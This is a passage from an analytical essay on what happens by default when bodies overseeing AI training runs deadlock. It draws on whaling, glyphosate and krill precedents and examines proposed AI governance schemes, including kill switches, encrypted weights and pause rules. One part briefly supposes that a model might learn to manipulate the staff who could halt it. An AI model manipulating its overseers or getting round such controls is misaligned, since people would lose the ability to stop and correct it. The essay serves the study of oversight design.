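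If all the leading developers slowed together, nobody's lead would shrink. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) asked for this, as did an employee letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei proposed independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), the evaluators were the only one of these steps that Anthropic committed to without waiting for others.

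Conditional promises of this kind also default to continued training. Two companies that each promise to halt if the other does will both keep training, without breaking their word, until one moves first. To change that, they would need to agree on a date when both stop, or on somebody who can tell them both to stop. The essay is compatible with Anthropic's revised policy, since Amodei wants everybody to slow down and the policy describes what Anthropic will do until everybody agrees to. Anthropic postponed its next large model on its own despite the competitive argument.

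### What a halt costs

A halt most obviously leaves chips idle, and it also makes staff wait for their results. These losses are limited, and a committee can estimate them before it votes. Giving the machines other work reduces the losses further, but that work then has its own deadlines and people who defend it.

Delay also postpones whatever good the model would have done. If it would have helped to find a medicine, some patients the medicine would have saved will die before it arrives. Defenders of a pause reply that an accident could do far more harm than a month's delay. To compare the two roughly, let *V* be the value today of all the benefits the technology will ever bring, and suppose that people discount the future at 5% a year, or about 0.4% a month. Delaying all the benefits by a month then loses about 0.4% of *V*. If an accident would forfeit all of *V*, the delay is worthwhile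 if it reduces the chance of that accident by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

People who care more about patients alive now will use a higher discount rate. At 20% a year, the halt would have to reduce the risk of an accident by about 1.5 percentage points. If the accident would do harm in addition to the lost benefits, a smaller reduction is enough, but the halt still has to reduce the risk. A month spent repairing the test environment may well do that, but a month spent waiting for the committee's next meeting probably won't.

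Critics of pauses also argue that chips pile up while training is halted. When it resumes, developers can make a much bigger jump than they would have made in ordinary steps, and researchers will have had no chance to study the models in between. People often call this a hardware overhang, and its size depends on how long the halt lasts. If a developer's computing power doubles every year, its next run can be about 8% larger after a six-week halt than it could have been at the start, and twice as large after a year. The argument is therefore weak against pauses like those of 2026 and much stronger against a long industry-wide halt.

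Even a long halt need not end in a jump. A committee can approve a restart at the size of the halted run and require another vote before anything larger. Chip makers might also produce less if nobody could use their chips for large runs. The critics' better reply is that training methods keep improving during a halt, so a limit on computing would not prevent the jump. But those improvements also mean that a pause sets the developer back less than it seems to, because the developer recovers part of the lost progress on restart. It is hard to argue both that a pause sets developers back disastrously and that they will catch up as soon as it ends.

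### When each default does better

The default decides the outcome only when the committee is closely divided, which in the committee of nine means that four or five members want to halt. Suppose that in such cases halting is right with probability *p*. Let *H* be the harm from continuing a run that should have been halted, and *D* the harm from halting a run that should have continued. Continuing is the better default if *p* × *H* is less than (1 − *p*) × *D*. If the committee's division indicates that halting and continuing are equally likely to be right, *p* is a half and continuing is the better default if *H* is less than *D*.

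*D*, the loss from a mistaken halt, and *H*, the loss from a mistaken continuation, both depend on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose a mistaken halt loses 2 units a month, a mistaken continuation loses 1, and the committee takes three months to find the six votes needed to correct either. Then *D* is 6 and *H* is 3, so continuing is the better default. If the mistaken continuation also has a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000, *H* rises to 13 and halting is better. Members may therefore disagree about the default only because they disagree about the probability of a permanent loss.

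Continuing works better as the default when failed tests reveal danger early enough for the committee to act, and when further training would reveal things that tests of a checkpoint can't. The case for continuing is stronger if a halt would give influence to a less careful rival, or if it would be hard to end because staff have left or members refuse to vote for a restart. A time limit on halts partly solves the problem of ending them, since it reduces *D* without changing *H*.

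Halting is the better default when the first clear sign of danger could be the accident itself, when the project's lead is longer than the halt, when its rivals have halted too, or when engineers have specific repairs to make. These conditions can change during a run. A small early run is unlikely to do anything permanent, and its developers may learn a lot from it. Later in training, the possible losses are larger, and the copies already saved may be capable enough for developers to answer most of the safety questions with them. This is another reason to make continuing easy at first and require more votes for it as the run goes on, as Strulovici proposed for different reasons.

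## What has happened elsewhere when a committee could not agree?

The committee of nine is invented, but several real bodies have failed to agree when voting on an activity already underway. The bodies that regulate whaling, pesticides in the European Union and fishing around Antarctica all have high voting thresholds, and deadlock led to a different kind of outcome in each.

### Whaling

A group of mostly whaling countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. It set up the International Whaling Commission, in which each member country has one vote. According to the treaty text on GovInfo, the US government's document archive, a simple majority of the members voting settles most questions, but action under Article V requires three quarters. That article covers the Schedule, a set of binding rules attached to the treaty that includes the catch limits.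 Raising or lowering a catch limit therefore takes three quarters of the votes, not counting abstentions.

Article V also lets a government opt out of a new rule by objecting within 90 days of being notified of it. Once one government has objected, the others get extra time to do the same, so a country that would accept a limit only if its rivals did can wait to see whether they object.

The International Whaling Commission used to set a single Antarctic limit for all the large whales, measured in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. In the late 1950s the usual limit was 15,000 units a season, temporarily lowered to 14,500. In 1958 the Commission voted to keep the lower figure, but Norway and other governments objected, as Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Schedule to the International Whaling Convention, 1946* (1959)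 records. The limit returned to 15,000 for the 1959–60 season.

Even that limit worked only while the whaling countries stayed in the treaty. In 1959, after months of talks, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway could not agree how to divide the Antarctic catch. Norway left, and the Netherlands followed. The Commission then suspended the overall limit for the next two seasons, which helped bring them back.

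In 1960 the International Whaling Commission appointed three experts in population dynamics to study the Antarctic stocks, and it considered their reports at its July 1963 meeting, according to *Some developments in Antarctic whaling, 1962–64* (1964). The catch limit, which had returned to 15,000 blue whale units for 1962–63, fell to 10,000 for 1963–64. Neither limit restrained the fleets, which caught about 11,300 units in the first season and 8,400 in the second because there were too few whales left to fill the quota.

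At the 1964 meeting, members could not agree on a lower limit. The 10,000-unit limit had covered only one season, so the treaty now set no overall Antarctic limit. The whaling countries agreed among themselves on 8,000 units and caught about 7,000. Members who wanted to protect whales needed three quarters of the votes, and when they fell short, the whalers had either a limit too high to restrain them or no limit. In May 1965 the Commission agreed on 4,500 units for the following season, about two thirds of the latest catch. It formally approved the figure in July but still could not divide it among Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Antarctic Whaling* (1965).

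Winning the vote was not always enough either, because governments that objected to a ban were not bound by it. The Commission closed the last part of the Antarctic where countries could still hunt blue whales, and the ban took effect on 22 January 1965. An official notice in a compendium by the US Marine Mammal Commission lists Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union as having objected. *New whaling agreements*, an account of the 1965 meetings, gives this as an example of how little a new ban might achieve. The ban bound only countries with no fleets hunting there. By the early 1970s, Antarctic blue whales had fallen to well under 1% of their original number.

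### The same threshold after 1982

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set every commercial catch limit to zero from the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions. The proposal needed three-quarters of the yes and no votes, or 24 of 32.

Changing a catch limit still takes a three-quarters majority, but that rule now protects whales. The moratorium has no expiry date. It came with a promise to review the decision by 1990 and consider other limits, but that promise did not change the reversion point, so when members could not agree on new commercial limits, the limit stayed at zero.

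In 2006 the Commission voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the moratorium no longer necessary. A resolution takes only a simple majority and does not change the Schedule. Lifting the moratorium would have taken 49 votes with the same 65 members voting. In 2018 Japan proposed a package of reforms that would have allowed some commercial whaling to resume. The package needed 51 votes and got 27, with 41 against.

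The moratorium's opponents have mostly avoided it by opting out or leaving. Norway objected in 1982 and resumed commercial whaling in 1993 while remaining a member. Japan left in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters. Iceland left and then rejoined with a reservation that exempted it. But no country has resumed commercial whaling in the Antarctic. The moratorium has held for most members for forty years, including periods when it could not have won a new vote.

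The Commission treats whaling by indigenous communities differently. It sets quotas for these hunts for a few years at a time, and for a long time it held a renewal vote that needed a three-quarters majority. In 2012 the vote to renew Greenland's quota failed. Greenland then had no quota under the treaty, but it set one for itself and went on hunting. In 2014 the Commission approved a new quota by 46 votes to 11, with 3 abstentions, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group that opposed it. In 2018 members agreed to something closer to a stop vote. From 2026, such quotas would extend automatically if scientists advised that the hunt did not harm the stock and the hunters asked for no change.

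### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. The EU's agencies disagree, and the dispute has made every decision about it contentious.

The EU approves the active ingredients of pesticides for a limited period, and glyphosate's approval was due to end on 15 December 2022. Its manufacturers had applied for renewal three years earlier, but the scientific assessment was running late. Because the delay was not the applicants' fault, EU law required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to extend the approval by a year, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2660* (2023).

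In July 2023 the European Food Safety Authority finished its assessment, and the Commission drafted a ten-year renewal. A committee of member states voted on it on 13 October, but neither renewal nor rejection got the qualified majority it needed. An appeal committee, also made up of member states, voted on 16 November with the same result. Seventeen states supported renewal, but they had only about 42% of the population, short of the required 65%. Three voted against, and the other seven abstained, including Germany, France and Italy, the three largest states.

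The decision then passed to the Commission. In a statement that the University of Reading (2023) reproduced, the Commission said that with no majority in either direction it was "obliged to adopt a decision" before the approval ran out. On 28 November it renewed the approval until 15 December 2033.

If nobody had acted, glyphosate's approval would have expired on 15 December 2023, and member states would have had to withdraw products containing it, usually after a period for using up stocks. The legal reversion point was therefore a ban, but it was very unlikely to take effect, because the law required the Commission to decide before the deadline and to move the deadline if the assessment was late.

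The Commission had to decide, and it could have decided against renewal. In questions and answers published by EUbusiness (2023), it said it would renew because the food safety authority had found no critical areas of concern. But it had also written the draft the states were voting on. The Commission could adopt its own proposal after the states had failed to approve it, whereas a superintendent in Romer and Rosenthal's school referendums had to accept the fall-back if the budget failed.

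The expiry date made the glyphosate vote look like a renewal vote, but for the member states it worked more like a stop vote. Those that wanted glyphosate off the market could not achieve this by withholding support. They would have needed a qualified majority against it. A government whose own parties disagreed lost nothing by abstaining, since the Commission would make the decision and take most of the blame.

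This procedure has the advantage that it always produces a decision, made by a body that has a scientific assessment and must publish its reasons. The regulation also caps the amount farmers can normally use at 1.44 kilograms per hectare a year, and tells member states to look closely at effects such as the risk to small plant-eating mammals. The Commission can review the approval at any time. But governments representing more than half the EU's population had declined to support the ten-year approval, and opponents who want it to end earlier now need the Commission to take the first step.

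The EU's glyphosate vote required a qualified majority for either renewal or rejection, which is close to the symmetrical rule that Goodin and List described. The EU handles deadlock by naming another body to decide. A committee overseeing a training run could do the same when neither halting nor continuing gets six votes, but it would matter who decides. If it is the chief executive who proposed the run, the members who want to halt are in the position of Austria, one of the three states that voted against glyphosate. If it is an outside regulator, members who expect the regulator to agree with them have less reason to compromise.

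### Antarctic krill

Krill are small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat, and companies catch them for fish feed and omega-3 supplements. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages the fishery. Its 27 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a measure.

Until 2024, two measures restrained the krill fishery in the south-west Atlantic, where nearly all the fishing takes place. The first, which is still in force, caps the total catch at a "trigger level" of 620,000 tonnes a year. Under CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024), the cap stays until members agree on a procedure for dividing a larger 5.61 million tonne limit among smaller areas. The second, Measure 51-07, dated from 2009 and limited how much of the 620,000 tonnes boats could take in each of four subareas, so that they would not concentrate on the places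 where predators feed. In Subarea 48.1, around the Antarctic Peninsula, the limit was 155,000 tonnes.

Measure 51-07 had an expiry date, and members had lately been extending it a year at a time. At the October 2024 meeting they were also negotiating a larger package. Catch limits would rise during a three-year trial, but only if members agreed on a protected area near the peninsula, and 51-07 would stay in force during the preparations. China objected to making the new limits depend on the protected area, and Russia rejected the scientific and legal case for combining them. When the package failed, the chair proposed extending 51-07 alone for another year. Members did not reach consensus on that either, and CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-third meeting of the Commission* (2024) records that the measure would therefore expire.

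The safeguard expired without anyone having to propose abolishing it. According to the report, China told the meeting that the expiry "was not a request, but rather was a natural outcome of its text". Russia argued that the overall cap, which remained, provided the precaution. Under the consensus rule, any single member could block renewal, and accounts differ about who did. *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) blames both countries, while Australia and the United States told the next year's meeting that a single member, which they did not name, had prevented the renewal.

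The new default was the 620,000-tonne cap, known as the trigger level, with no division among the subareas. In the 2024/25 season boats caught krill faster than ever before, and the fishery closed on 1 August 2025 after reaching the trigger level for the first time. According to CCAMLR's Scientific Committee, the total catch was 624,917 tonnes, of which 359,226 tonnes (57%) came from Subarea 48.1. The subarea's catch was more than double the year before and 2.3 times its old limit. The committee noted that this could not have happened if 51-07 had remained in place, although sea ice and the movements of the krill may also have affected where boats fished.

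How much damage this did is harder to say. The Scientific Committee judged that the cap alone was "not precautionary" because the catch was so concentrated, but also noted that measures of concentration don't directly show the effect on the ecosystem. China said there had been no negative ecological effects. Voluntary restraint only partly replaced the lapsed rule. Chile told the 2025 meeting that its own fleet had left Subarea 48.1 once the catch there reached 155,000 tonnes, while other members pointed out that the industry association had promised to follow the old division but that this had not happened.

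### Trying to get the safeguard back

By the October 2025 meeting, members who wanted to spread the catch needed consensus to restore 51-07, when previously they had needed it only to extend the rule. The year before, letting the rule lapse had at least looked like a step backwards. Now its absence was the starting point, and members who wanted larger catches could ask for something in return for bringing it back. According to CCAMLR (2025), New Zealand complained that one member would accept a division of the catch only with substantial increases and without adequate protected areas. This is close to what Barry called an offensive veto.

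Some members proposed readopting 51-07 unchanged, but that failed. Norway had proposed a plan to allow nearly 1.2 million tonnes in total, divided among areas and seasons, and then offered an interim version, which also failed. So did a draft resolution from the United States that would only have recorded what members seemed to agree on. The American delegation said that "none of us this year like the status quo", but it survived. Callander and Martin's model of decay suggests that a policy everyone dislikes should be easy to replace, but the model has only one proposer and one voter. At CCAMLR several members had proposals, and each proposal had to satisfy all 27 members.

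The members who wanted larger catches were blocked too, because raising the cap also takes consensus. Australia took some comfort in having "retained the trigger limit". Meanwhile, China's fleet grew from four large trawlers to five in 2025, and the Norwegian company Aker BioMarine announced a new vessel for 2026, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). Because the total catch is fixed but not divided, each boat has a reason to catch as much as it can before the others do.

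In 2026 the fishery reached the trigger level on 12 August. Tina Schoolmeester, who led a report on krill management published that October, told The New Indian Express (*Antarctic krill fishing*, 2026) that "the system is working", in the sense that fishing stopped at the cap, but that boats were taking more krill in less time and from fewer areas.

The 2026 meeting, from 19 to 30 October, did not change this. Members could not agree on how to divide the trigger level among areas, according to Russia's fisheries research institute, whose account appears in Fishnews' *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ*. Norway again proposed larger catches and again failed to win consensus, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026). Members did not agree on the protected area either, although campaigners quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic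 Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* (2026) thought the talks had brought it closer.

The same members, in the same fishery and under the same voting rule, kept the cap but lost the division. The cap was to last until members agreed on something better, so it stayed in place when they disagreed, while the division had an end date and expired without a new agreement. People often recommend expiry clauses as a precaution, and a clause ending permission to fish would have been one, but this clause ended a restriction.

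CCAMLR members have also disagreed about what the default was. According to the commission's 2024 report, boats fished for Patagonian toothfish in Subarea 48.3 in 2022, 2023 and 2024 although members had adopted no measure for those seasons. Britain, which administers the nearby island of South Georgia, licensed the boats itself. The United States held that there should be no fishing without a measure. If an agreement doesn't specify the default, the country or company that controls the activity will probably decide it.

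### How the cases compare

The table covers whaling twice because the default changed while the threshold stayed the same.

| | Who needed the votes | What deadlock left in place | Did harm build up? | Could members leave or opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic whaling, early 1960s | Members who wanted lower catches | An ineffective limit, or none | Yes, stocks collapsed | Yes, and several did |
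| Commercial whaling since the moratorium | Members who wanted to resume whaling | A limit of zero | Not to the whales | Yes: Norway objected and Japan left |
| Glyphosate, 2023 | Both sides | A decision by the European Commission | Disputed | No, though states control individual products |
| Krill, since 2024 | Members who wanted to spread the catch, and members who wanted a bigger one | The total cap, without area limits | Uncertain | Yes, but a veto made it unnecessary |

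The early whaling case most resembles the stop vote in the table of rising risks. Harm grew every season, and the members who wanted to halt it kept falling short of the threshold. Stopping was easier than it is likely to be for a training run, because hunting whales becomes less profitable as they grow scarce. By 1965 the whaling countries were giving up catches that they could hardly have made. A training run usually becomes more valuable as the model improves, so the members who want to continue may want it more with each month.

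The krill case shows that a safeguard can lapse while the activity stays limited, because members had more than one rule, each with its own default. In a training run, a requirement to test the model every month might lapse while the limit on computing continued. A committee that checked only whether the run still had a limit would miss the lapse.

Exit matters more for some projects than for others. Members of the whaling commission owned their fleets, so a country that lost a vote could leave and keep hunting, and the threat of leaving made strict limits harder to adopt. Countries that train a model jointly would be in a similar position if each had its own chips and a copy of the weights. Members of a company's oversight committee can't take the run with them when they resign. The company itself is closer to Norway, since being able to rewrite its safety policy gives it something like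 a right to object. High thresholds for continuing could also drive members away, as the moratorium eventually drove out Japan, and a joint project may have to weigh that risk against the protection the thresholds give.

The biggest difference from AI training is speed. CCAMLR meets once a year, so each failure to restore the division of the krill catch lasted a whole season. The whaling commission now normally meets every two years. Even the glyphosate decision, which had a deadline and a procedure for breaking deadlock, took 46 days from the first vote to the renewal. Anthropic's announced delay to its next large model was six weeks, and some training runs are not much longer. If a committee needed 46 days to resolve a deadlock, the default would apply for most, and perhaps all, of such a run.

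A training run produces information much faster than a whale population. The whaling commission waited three years for its experts to report, whereas engineers can see a failed test or an alert within hours. But somebody has to be able to act on the alert without waiting for a vote. The krill fishery has a rule that closes the season when the catch reaches 620,000 tonnes, whatever members think of the limit that year. In 2025 the boats overshot by less than 1%, even though members had been unable to agree on almost anything else.

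## Which default do current AI laws and proposals set?

The countries that fish for krill agreed on a cap before they deadlocked, but governments have no such agreement about AI training. Researchers have drafted rules for a joint project of several countries and for a project under the US government, as well as a treaty that would ban the largest runs. The European Union also has a law that covers the most capable models. Under any of these, the people in charge of a run could disagree while it is underway. The drafters were mostly thinking about other problems, so a reader has to work out the default from clauses on voting, emergencies and enforcement.

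### A joint project with one majority shareholder

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a research note with a plain-English draft treaty attached. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The plan is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Member countries would pay for one project, ban frontier training outside it, and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the work. The writer expects many of the details to be wrong and offers them to give people something specific to criticise.

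The draft treaty has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They vote by equity, unlike the committee of nine. The United States has 52% and the other eight together have 15%. Other countries and companies can buy 23%, and the last 10% goes to countries in "good standing", mainly those that don't train frontier models without permission.

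Nine kinds of decision need two thirds of the vote, including choosing the company that does the work, deciding when to deploy a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. Starting, continuing and halting a training run are not among them. Under the draft, "All other decisions are made by majority of vote share", so the United States controls those three decisions.

For a run in progress, a stop vote and a renewal vote therefore have the same result, as they did in the committee of nine under simple majority rule. The run halts if the United States wants it to, and otherwise continues even if every other voter objects. The members can't deadlock, but the US government can still fail to reach a decision, in which case the run continues because nobody has ordered otherwise.

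Forethought intended something like this. Its *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions and "letting the US call the shots day to day". This makes the US more likely to join and the project less likely to get bogged down. There is also a safety argument, since only one government needs convincing after a bad test result. But Forethought also counts the ability to pause for a few months among the main benefits of a joint project. The draft gives that ability to one member, and the other eight, who would also suffer from an accident, have to hope that member uses it.

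One of the two supermajority clauses that might still affect a run makes "Enforcement of Intelsat for AGI's agreements" a major decision. If a run breaks the project's own safety rules and halting it is an ordinary decision, the United States can halt it alone. If halting it counts as enforcement, it takes a two-thirds vote, which the United States can block alone. Members may train a model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ operations (the calculations used in training) only if the project approves, and approval is not on the list of major decisions. So the United States could approve its own companies' runs and refuse everybody else's, while acting against an unapproved run would take a two-thirds vote.

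The other clause is that development "will follow a responsible scaling policy, to be agreed upon by a supermajority". A scaling policy, like Anthropic's, sets out the safeguards that a developer needs as its models become more capable. The draft doesn't specify what applies if members can't agree on one. "Will follow" suggests that there can be no development without a policy, so a blocking minority could hold up the first run. But a majority could just as well claim that training may begin while the talks continue.

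The order of events would probably decide which reading prevails. Choosing a company also takes a two-thirds vote, so before the project has hired anyone, members who want a strict policy can refuse to approve the contract until they get it. Once the company has its contract and a run is underway, they lose that leverage and have to negotiate while training continues. The policy could also set the default for every later run, for instance by requiring a run to halt at a certain test result until members vote to resume. Members who care about the default have reason to settle it when they negotiate the policy, because nothing else in the draft gives them a vote on it.

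The number of members that can block the policy depends on what the two thirds is a share of, which is Vermeule's question about thresholds again. The United States has 52% and needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds, and the other eight founders have 15 between them. If the two thirds is a share of all equity and nobody else has bought in yet, almost any one of the eight can block. But companies that buy shares get no votes. If only the founders can vote and the two thirds is a share of their votes, the United States has 52 out of 67, or 78%, and can pass major decisions alone. The main text of the note prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which means six of nine. The draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

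The supermajority protects other members in decisions about deployment, but the draft doesn't define "deployment". If the term covers a company's own staff using an unfinished model, that use needs a two-thirds vote. If it means release to customers, staff can use the model with the majority's approval, at a stage when it may be least tested.

### Kill switches and encrypted weights

Every data centre in the plan would have "kill switches which leadership from all founding members have access to". Forethought intends them to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI". The note doesn't discuss using them if a test goes badly.

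The wording allows two arrangements. If each founding member can use the switch alone, any one of nine governments can halt a run that the majority wants to continue, whatever the voting rules are. The run would continue by default in law, but in practice that would depend on the most worried government. If several members must act together, the switch is closer to a stop vote with an unknown threshold. The note also has no rule on what happens after the switch is used. Members might treat a safety halt as a breach of the treaty, which would discourage governments from using the switch for anything short of the emergency it was meant for.

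Another safeguard against the United States could make restarting a run harder than halting it. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt model weights and give each founding member a part, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. A run needs unencrypted weights, so if the project encrypts the latest checkpoint when a run halts, resuming would take the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States would then need at least five others, although the voting rules let it resume alone. Whether this would happen depends on whether the encryption covers unfinished models, which the note does not specify.

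### A government project that anybody can stop

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took over AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. In the project she describes, an act of Congress gives a civilian-led board of technical experts binding authority over training at each new level of computing power.

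The board also votes at checkpoints, by which she means stages of the project rather than saved copies of the model. Checkpoints come before pre-training, after it, before staff use the model internally, and whenever the project wants to give the model more access to systems, data or computing. At each one, the technical team presents a safety case and the board "must vote by a supermajority to permit progression". If the team can't make the case, the project stays where it is. Her proposal therefore requires a renewal vote between stages, and a blocking minority of the board can keep the project from going further.

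Within a stage, the run would continue without a vote. But any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt it at once if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. They would instruct a designated senior colleague, the only intermediary, who would carry out the halt. People would take turns in this role, and the project would keep whoever held it away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The President could also order a halt, but only through the same person, because the data centres would have no outside connection that could carry a remote shutdown. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the staff's power to the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

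Within about an hour of the halt, the person responsible might have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer pauses need more senior sign-off, and the board has the final say on whether to extend the pause or resume training.

She also suggests that the project could require simple majorities for reversible, lower-risk decisions and supermajorities for consequential, possibly irreversible ones, such as resuming a training run after a pause.

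Suppose the board has five members, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the bodies she takes as a model, and a supermajority is four. A training run that is already underway needs no vote to continue. If an engineer halts it, restarting it takes four votes, so any two members can keep it halted. Without the engineer's halt, those two members could not have stopped the run by voting, and even four members would have had to call a meeting to stop it. One engineer can therefore switch the threshold from protecting the run to protecting the halt, even if no board member changes their mind.

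### When a pause needs signatures at both ends

These rules contain two different defaults for a run that somebody has halted. If a longer pause needs more senior sign-off, a pause that nobody signs off on should lapse, and training resumes. But Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends that the technical team present a safety case to the board before training resumes, and if resuming takes a supermajority, the pause continues when the board can't agree. Suppose the board is split three to two in favour of resuming. Whoever writes the agenda then decides the outcome, because a motion to extend the pause would fail and the run would restart, while a motion to resume would also fail and the run would stay halted.

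One sensible way to combine the rules is to let the sign-offs govern the first few hours, while staff find out whether the threat is real, and let the board's rule govern anything longer. A charter would still need a sentence on what happens if the board has met and not decided.

The choice of default also affects whether engineers halt a run. Like the middle member in Dziuda and Loeper's three-member example, an engineer who wants an hour to look into something odd in the logs may hesitate to halt the run if two board members could then keep it halted for months. Car factory workers find it easy to pull the cord partly because the line soon starts again. Engineers would have less reason to hesitate if staff could clear a false alarm without going to the board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to resolve concerns at a lower level where they can, but she warns that a hasty patch may only hide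 the behaviour that caused the alarm.

She worries more about the opposite problem, that someone could use false alarms to sabotage the project. Requiring senior sign-off for pauses longer than an hour would reduce that risk. Alternatively, staff could request a pause but not order one, and the compliance or risk team would review the request quickly. This changes the default, because the run continues during the review. She considers an immediate halt more cautious, since nobody can yet rule out a danger that develops within hours.

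A halt under these rules could last a very long time. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should hold strictly to its safety cases, but that nobody may be able to write a watertight one for a very advanced model before the project is able to train it, so pauses are likely to be necessary. If resuming also takes a supermajority, a minority of the board can insist on the full standard each time, and her reasoning is a good argument for doing so. People who fear losing control of AI will see this as the point of the scheme, but a president who thinks China is catching up will not. The President can halt a run alone, but only the board can resume it.

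### A treaty that starts from a halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI with fifteen articles and a commentary. They don't think governments are ready to sign it.

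The draft treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. This limit is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as much, and about 30 models are above 10²⁵, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, the draft limits further training to 10²³ operations. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need permission, and smaller ones don't.

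Above the limit, the default is a halt, and no vote is needed to impose it. Changing the limit is the job of an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a technical body that answers to it. The council acts by consensus, and the draft is unusual in stating what happens when a vote fails: "If consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted." The technical body can propose new limits, but either country can veto them. Amending the treaty also takes consensus, and the treaty has no end date. According to the proposal, this protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. The moratorium on commercial whaling adopted in 1982 has a similar default.

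The same rule makes the limit hard to lower, and an unchanged limit could become less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about two years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would have needed 10²⁵ before, a scale that GPT-4 was the first to pass. Hacker and Pierson call this kind of change drift. To prevent it, Scher and colleagues would ban research that improves training methods. If some of that research continues despite the ban, the limit has to be lowered to stay as strict, and one country can refuse.

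In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limit immediately, but the change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it. Suppose a discovery makes training much cheaper and the head cuts the limit to 10²³. If China wants to keep the lower limit and the United States doesn't, the limit returns to 10²⁴ after thirty days. The krill measure lapsed in the same way in 2024. If emergency changes instead lasted until both countries agreed to lift them, the rule would protect the more cautious country, but one official could permanently change the treaty's main limit if either country wanted to keep the change.

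### Runs that the treaty allows

A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations cannot begin until an American and a Chinese inspector at the site both approve it in writing, so the default before a run is that it does not happen. The draft doesn't give the inspectors a way to withdraw their approval later, so once a run has started, the default is that it continues. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, and the pause lasts "until it deems it safe for the training run to proceed".

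This works well if nobody on the council objects, but council members can veto the technical body's decisions. On a literal reading, the United States could veto a pause order for a run in California, and the run would go on. It would have to veto promptly, because once the pause is in place, lifting it is another decision of the technical body, which China could veto. The draft doesn't settle whether a veto cancels an order that has already taken effect, or how soon a country must use it. Which country gets its way in a disagreement over a run in progress would depend on those two details.

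The rule on monitoring is clearer. If the technical body concludes that inspectors can't establish what a set of AI chips is doing, the operator must switch the chips off until the inspectors can. Unresolved doubt about the model's behaviour, however, may not lead to a halt.

The draft has no clause for training runs already underway when the treaty takes effect. The ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations has no grace period, so a run already past that limit should stop on the first day. A run still below it could fall under either of two clauses with different limits. If it counts as an ordinary run, it can go up to 10²⁴ operations, but it would have needed the inspectors' approval before it began, which it could not have obtained. If the partly trained model counts as an AI that existed before the treaty, further training is limited to 10²³ operations.

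The choice of reading hardly matters for a large company. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. At the same rate, 100,000 of them would use up an allowance of 10²³ in 17 minutes and reach 10²⁴ in under three hours, so the run would end that day under either reading. A smaller developer could lose a good deal. If it were halfway through a run of 5 × 10²³ operations, it might be able to finish under the first reading but could do less than half of the remaining training under the second.

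The bigger gap is between the legal default and what happens in practice. Countries have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find their large groups of chips, declare them and bring them into monitored facilities. Until then, a run stops only if the company's own government forces it to stop. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that kept training for those 120 days despite the ban could perform about 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit. The authors expect intelligence agencies to know about a data centre of that size already, and they suggest that countries could deal with the largest ones first, within ten days. That seems sensible, because the runs that worry them most are in the data centres that are easiest to find.

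The treaty would change the default from training to a halt, and both countries would have to agree either to start the halt or to end it. A government that wants a halt now but may want to resume later is therefore in the same position as bloc B, which refused a pause it liked because bloc A could prevent the restart. Withdrawing from the treaty would not help much, since a country has to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues make withdrawal difficult because they think that a halt may need to last for decades, and that if one country left to build superintelligence, others might follow. They suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a research field with a several-year record of solving the relevant problems, but leave the details for later. Settling those details before signing would make it easier for a hesitant country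 to agree, provided that someone other than the two governments judged whether the conditions had been met.

### The EU's AI Act

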